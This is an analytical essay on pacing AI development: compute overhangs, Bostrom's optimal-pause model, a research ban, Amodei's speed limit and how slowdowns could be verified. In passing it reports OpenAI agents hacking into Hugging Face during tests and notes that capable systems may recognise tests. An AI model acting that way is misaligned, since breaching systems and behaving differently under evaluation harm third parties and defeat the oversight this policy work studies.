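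Regulators could avoid most of that jump by raising the limit in steps. A government can decide when to relax a law and by how much, which isn't possible with a scientific breakthrough. It could also limit chip production so that no large stock builds up. That may be easier than limiting ideas, because advanced chips depend on a few manufacturers and a fragile supply chain across several countries.

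A limit on pretraining loss alone would leave more room for an overhang. Companies that reached it could keep buying chips and use them for reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan notes, doesn't affect pretraining loss. Tadepalli favours restricting research compute. METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli calculates that the share is less than half after allowing for the extra research compute that the company would have had reason to add as its researchers became more productive. If he is right, limiting research compute would slow research considerably even after AI had taken over much of the labour.

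### Whether rivals catch up

A delay that affects only the leading developer gives the others time to catch up, and catching up takes fewer chips every year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. An older estimate, for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, was a factor of about 3 a year. The table shows how long a rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need to match the leader's present model at each rate, if it could use the same improvements.

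| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to match the leader's present model |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI) | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 1.1 years |

If the leader keeps moving, the rival only reaches a level the leader passed between one and four years earlier. If the leader stops for four years and the rival doesn't, the rival catches up in every case but the first, where it nearly does.

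Efficient training also makes rivals harder to monitor. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that the low compute figures for Claude undermine proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous systems. A commenter points out that Anthropic's figure covers most of its 2026 models and that the most capable ones may have used more compute. Even so, a longer delay gives more developers the means to build such systems, unless they also have to slow down.

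Several developers of similar strength could be safer than one in one way, because they make it harder for a single company or government to seize power. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slow takeoff as one in which many companies and states compete and nobody controls the outcome. In a fast takeoff, whoever has the first system controls the process but must have prepared for it without trial and error. Christiano also hopes that widely used, trustworthy AI would take the opportunities a dangerous system might otherwise exploit, for example by securing computers the dangerous system could have hacked.

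Competition also makes a cautious developer more likely to fall behind. A developer that is a year ahead can test a system for nine months and still release it first. With a two-month lead, the same tests would put it seven months behind. Byrnes thinks the only realistic way to smooth out the takeoff he expects is for one group to keep its algorithms secret and use a large lead for testing, and that even this would gain months at best. He also doubts that many weaker systems could restrain a superintelligence, since it could outbid or defeat all of them.

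Whether rivals make the later period safer therefore depends partly on how sudden the jump is. In a gradual takeoff, competitors with similar systems could check one another, and people would have time to see which developers were taking risks. In a sudden takeoff, more competitors would mostly mean more people who could be the first to make a fatal mistake. A slowdown that applied to all the leading developers could preserve the leader's extra time for testing, but it would also have to cover smaller developers once they could build the same systems with far fewer chips.

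## Whether delay is worth more before or after AI can do the research

A company or government that can delay AI by only a year or two has to choose when. It could slow the research that leads to a very capable system, or let that research run and then hold back the finished system. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that holding back the finished system is often better. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think this would be far too late and want to stop the research itself. In 2026, AI companies and their critics published several plans for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI research is automated or how fast capabilities rise.

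### What a delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so many people it could have saved would die during a delay. He compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

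Bostrom starts with a simple calculation in which people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, that average would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability *p* of killing everyone would give people an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *p* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *p* would have to be below 33%.

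People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. For a launch *t* years from now, Bostrom calculates the expected remaining years of life as:

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−m₀*t*)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀*t*) × (1 − p₀e^(−r*t*)) ÷ m₁

The part before the plus sign covers the years people live before the launch, and the part after it covers the years they can expect afterwards. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of extinction would be p₀ if the launch happened today, and it falls at rate r. Waiting adds to life expectancy until the risk has dropped to:

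(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

The table gives some of Bostrom's results, with a last column calculated from this formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 99% | Risk at which waiting stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | 58 years | 93% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 3% |
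| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

The best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and can also be short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. The last column shows the risk that remains at the best time to launch. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, there is still almost a one-in-five chance at that point that everyone will die.

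### A pause once the real system exists

In the simple model, all waiting is equally useful. Bostrom then splits the wait into the time until AGI exists and a deliberate pause from then until full deployment. He thinks people have more control over the pause, since the time to AGI depends largely on competition and on how hard the problem is.

Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Bostrom therefore assumes moderate progress, with the risk falling by 5% or 10% a year. Once AGI exists, researchers can test it directly, raise its capabilities slowly while looking for failures, and use it to help with their work. He expects rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns as the easier problems run out. The table shows one of his schedules and how it would reduce a risk that stood at 50% when AGI arrived.

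| Period after AGI arrives | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Next year | 25% | 26% |
| Next five years | 5% | 20% |
| After that | 2% | Falls very slowly |

The first 16 months of delay remove nearly half of the risk. The next five years remove only another six percentage points, and people keep dying of other causes during that time.

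*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best pause for several versions of this schedule. The results below assume that AGI would normally arrive in ten years and that safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. They also assume that a year of life after AGI is worth twice as much as one before it, and that people discount the future by 3% a year and are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives.

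| Risk if people launched today | Best pause if AGI takes ten years | Best launch date if people can also speed up AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 months | In 3.6 months |
| 20% | 3.6 months | In 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | In 1.3 years |
| 80% | 1.3 years | In 7.2 years |
| 95% | 1.3 years | In 10 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and people can speed up AGI, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. This brings the launch forward ten years but raises the chance of extinction at launch from 16% to about 26%, because people do ten fewer years of safety research before building AGI.

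When the risk starts at 80%, the best launch date is more than seven years away. Waiting reduces the risk fastest in the first 16 months after AGI. Outside that period, each additional year cuts it by the same 5%, whether before or after AGI. On this schedule, someone who wants a seven-year delay should make sure that at least 16 months of it come after the system exists, but the timing of the rest matters little.

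Bostrom summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This reverses the usual argument for approaching slowly, because the speed of human research would matter mainly for how soon it reaches the months when delay is useful.

Nobody would know the risk in advance, so Bostrom also models a developer who starts with no idea whether it is 1%, 99% or something in between and runs safety tests during the pause. The tests help only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. The chance of failing each test equals the system's current risk, so a very dangerous system usually fails, but a system with a 10% risk is hard to tell from one with 20%. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers can stop waiting when a system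 keeps passing.

### How much the numbers depend on the assumptions

The case for a late pause depends mostly on the burst of safety progress, and Bostrom chose its size without measurements. He has good reason to expect a burst, because researchers should learn more from studying the actual system than from studying a weaker one. But a more capable system may also be better at recognising tests. Lermen also argues that automation helps capability research more than alignment research, and this argument would apply during the pause too. If researchers learned no more per year from the actual system than from earlier ones, waiting after AGI would have no advantage over waiting before it.

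The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population, because most people are still far from old age. If the simple model used the actual death rate, and safety research cut the risk by 10% a year, it would favour waiting until the risk fell to about 6% instead of 19%. For a risk that started at 20%, that would mean waiting several years instead of eight months. This correction would probably lengthen the late pause as well, though the first months would still be the most useful.

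The length of life assumed after AGI hardly matters once it is large. Some critics call the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and one thinks that a million years would make immediate launch best in nearly every case. But with safety progress of 10% a year, raising the figure from 1,400 to a million years raises the risk at which waiting stops helping only from 18.6% to 19.2%. A longer life after AGI makes success more valuable, but it also makes it more important to survive the launch.

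Changes in ordinary death rates matter more. Bostrom calculates that if AGI were available today and the risk were 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If medicine suddenly gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, without help from superintelligence, the best pause would rise to 6.3 years, or to nearly 15 if people also discounted the future less. Critics complain that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. He agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He also thinks weaker AI systems might help produce it, which he counts as another reason to pause late.

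People would disagree about the best date even if they accepted the model. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little chance of surviving a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. Bostrom argues that society should move faster if it gives extra weight to the worst off, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

### Whether only existing people count

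Many critics reject counting only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and most people care at least somewhat about that. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider counting only living people the whole truth, but wanted to find out what follows from it because it might be part of a more complicated view. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

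The paper discusses concern for relatives. An old person may want to wait for a grandchild's sake, but a young person may want to hurry for a grandparent's, and Bostrom thinks these wishes might roughly cancel out. This argument applies to how long relatives live, but not to the wish that humanity should continue, which favours only caution.

Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer delay. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In the simple model, life expectancy is highest if people launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. If they would accept a life expectancy 10% shorter to protect future generations, they could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16%. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely and all future people counted.

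Another critic points out that the simple calculation treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, even though it would leave survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only what would raise life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology progress. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it means that life expectancy alone isn't enough to decide when to launch.

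The model also assumes that death is the worst outcome and that everyone would share the benefits. Critics worry that whoever controls the first superintelligence might deny other people longer lives or use it to dominate them permanently. If so, time spent on laws and checks against concentrated power would be worth more than the model implies, and people would have to do much of that work before the superintelligence exists.

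### AI could improve itself during the pause

Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, but AI may already have begun improving itself by then. A company can withhold a system from the public and still use it for research. Bostrom expects developers to use the system for safety research during the pause, and says the pause should ideally come before they scale it up fully. If they also let it work on its successor, the pause might achieve very little. In the earlier example of a 17-month acceleration, software would become about 64 times better during a 1.3-year pause, so researchers would end up testing a very different system from the one they started with.

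The pause would therefore have to cover research on more capable systems as well as sales to customers. A company would find this harder to accept, because the system would be most valuable for the research it would have to stop.

Bostrom's model assumes that an AI system can't cause extinction until people launch it. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face during tests, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Bostrom also considers a world that becomes more dangerous while people wait, for example because weaker AI helps terrorists make biological weapons. If the ordinary death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause for a system available today with a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to between six and seven months. But he doesn't model the danger of keeping the system in a laboratory. If that danger were large, a slower approach would be safer than a late pause, because people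 would spend the extra time with systems too weak to do irreversible harm.

### Who could pause, and how it could go wrong

Bostrom stresses that nobody can simply choose a date, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than no pause. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push the work into military projects with less public oversight. Enforcement might require a powerful surveillance system, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Chips could also accumulate during the pause and make the later jump in AI capabilities bigger.

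He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks any lead is only a few months long, and it is unclear who has it. A pause of that length would cover the first burst of safety progress in his schedule but not the year after it.

Governments could impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk of bad rules and of a ban that becomes permanent. An international agreement could prevent rivals from going ahead, but it would have to be enforced in every country that could build the system. Bostrom also suggests a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would both stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

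Some of his critics think his list of dangers is one-sided, and that the warning about pausing too early made more sense in 2023 than in 2026. He accepts that a failed campaign for a pause could still do some good, for example by bringing more money to safety research. Several of the dangers on his list also apply to the late pause he favours. A company that had just built the most valuable technology in history would be under enormous pressure to use it, and might well break a promise to pause unless somebody else could enforce it.

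### Stopping the research itself

Yudkowsky and Soares think waiting until AGI exists would probably be fatal. In *Why a research ban?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that controlling chips isn't enough and that research into better AI algorithms should be illegal too. They point out that a single 2017 paper, which introduced the transformer, made it practical to train useful language models on specialised commercial chips. Another such discovery might let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers. Governments would then need far more intrusive controls, which would fail sooner.

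On this view, the speed of human research matters a great deal because it determines when people lose the ability to stop. Mowshowitz uses "point of no return" for the time after which human decisions can no longer, in practice, change what happens. People might reach it by finding an algorithm that anyone can run, or by building a system that can do AI research itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say such a system could be one breakthrough away, or five. Each discovery people don't make would leave more time before that point, however fast progress is once AI takes over the research.

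Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom partly about how well safety research can work. In Bostrom's simple model, people should never launch a system that starts with a 99% risk if safety research makes no progress, but they should launch it after 16 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

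They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. They guess that a ban on publishing would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, as they would with someone enriching uranium in a garage. The ban would slow research, since large companies pay for most of it and couldn't easily hide thousands of staff. The uranium comparison is weaker for small groups, because they can work on an algorithm without the rare material and special equipment that enriching uranium takes, though they would still need chips to test it at scale.

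By late 2026, a ban would also have to cover research by AI systems. If a company couldn't hire people to look for better algorithms but could still use a million AI agents to do it, the ban would slow only human research, which matters less each year.

### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) covered it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by 2 August Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures. Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki both signed it. The signatories argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow them all together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier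 Lab Employee Open Letter* that they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and Sam Altman said developers may have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. A company can therefore pause training on its own, at least briefly and after an accident. It would be much harder to pause for a year before anything had gone wrong while competitors carried on.

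### Amodei's speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. On 30 November he published a more specific plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the risks depend on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles that Amodei wants in law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

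Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger new model help build the next one. This applies something like Bostrom's late pause to each new model instead of only once. People would have time to examine a model before it influenced its successor, while its mistakes were still easy to correct. The limit would also keep the time between generations from shrinking to a few days.

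The wait would probably delay superintelligence by less than one might expect, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. The estimate comes from a single takeoff model, but the reasoning is convincing because the previous AI model would usually be only slightly worse. A longer wait would have more effect, since the older model would fall further behind.

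Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days of delay, even if all work stopped during them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan, reports that Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The postponement may slow the company more than the 14-day wait, but it happens only once.

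David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to serve its own interests, as Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*. This is a fair worry about the audits and the evaluators inside companies, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small one. It is less convincing for the speed limit, which would hold back whoever had the strongest new model, often Anthropic. But a legal limit would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone, because its rivals would have to wait too. Anthropic's interest in the rules is a good reason for somebody else to set the thresholds, though it doesn't show that the rules are bad.

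### Moving researchers and chips to other work

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes preparing to pace AI research without yet deciding to do so. In an essay on the blog Noahpinion, Fist and Khan suggest that the government first identify which kinds of automated AI research would be severely dangerous, and at what level. If companies reached those thresholds, the government would encourage them to move staff and chips to other work. Some would go to deploying AI in other fields, with tools such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, and the rest to making AI safer or society less vulnerable, for example by repairing flaws in widely used software.

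Fist and Khan argue that this needn't slow innovation overall, because the people and chips would still be doing useful work. Thresholds could also appeal to people who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, since someone who thinks it impossible would expect companies never to reach them and so would lose little by agreeing. Fist and Khan also worry that politicians who hadn't prepared might respond to a crisis with a crude measure, and they give a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example.

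But many kinds of work serve several purposes. A better method for checking an AI system's reasoning, for example, might make the system both safer and better at research. Fist and Khan also want the United States to extend its lead in AI so that it has more time to manage the risks. A longer lead would make a late pause safer, but one reader objects that the country could extend its lead only by continuing the research that the plan might later restrict. Export controls on chips could instead lengthen the lead by slowing other countries, although this might make those countries less willing to enter any agreement.

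### Plan A

The AI Futures Project thinks this is too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States couldn't slow down alone for long enough.

The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. It would then try to negotiate an international slowdown such as its *Plan A*, which is meant to work even if the United States and China don't trust each other. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that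 authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

The disagreement is largely about how much safety work remains. If the work would take a year or two, a country with a lead might be able to finish it without its rivals' cooperation. If it would take ten years, no likely lead is long enough, and a slowdown is useful only if the rivals join it. Bostrom's schedule gives some support to both positions, since the first 16 months help most but may leave a risk of 26%, which few people would accept.

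### What outsiders would have to check

None of these plans would last long if companies or countries could cheat undetected. The evidence inspectors would need depends on which period a plan is meant to slow. In late 2026 people and AI were already sharing the research, so some plans would affect both the final period before the crossover and the time after it.

| Proposal | Period it would slow | What somebody would have to verify |
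|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's late pause | After AGI exists, probably after the crossover | That the developer isn't scaling up the system or using it to build a stronger one |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's research ban | The approach to the crossover | That nobody is secretly developing better algorithms, with or without AI |
| The employees' letter | Neither yet, but its tools could slow either | Whatever a later agreement limits |
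| Amodei's speed limit | The last part of the approach and the time after the crossover | When each model finished training, and what work it did during the wait |
| Fist and Khan's thresholds | Mainly the last steps to full automation | How much research AI does, and what companies use their staff and chips for |
| Plan A | The approach first, then later progress under an agreement | That both countries are keeping to the limits, including at secret sites |

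Amodei's speed limit is probably the easiest to check, because evaluators inside a company could read the records of what a new model had done. They would still have to decide what counts as helping to build the next model. A model that repairs a bug in the training code is clearly helping, but one that summarises research papers for an employee is a less obvious case.

An agreement between countries can't rely on that kind of access. Inspectors could tell fairly easily whether a large data centre was idle, since it would use little electricity. They would find it much harder to tell whether a busy one was serving customers or training a forbidden model. A short, complete stop may therefore be easier to police than a long, partial slowdown, but it would do far more harm per month, because hospitals and other customers would lose the use of those chips too.
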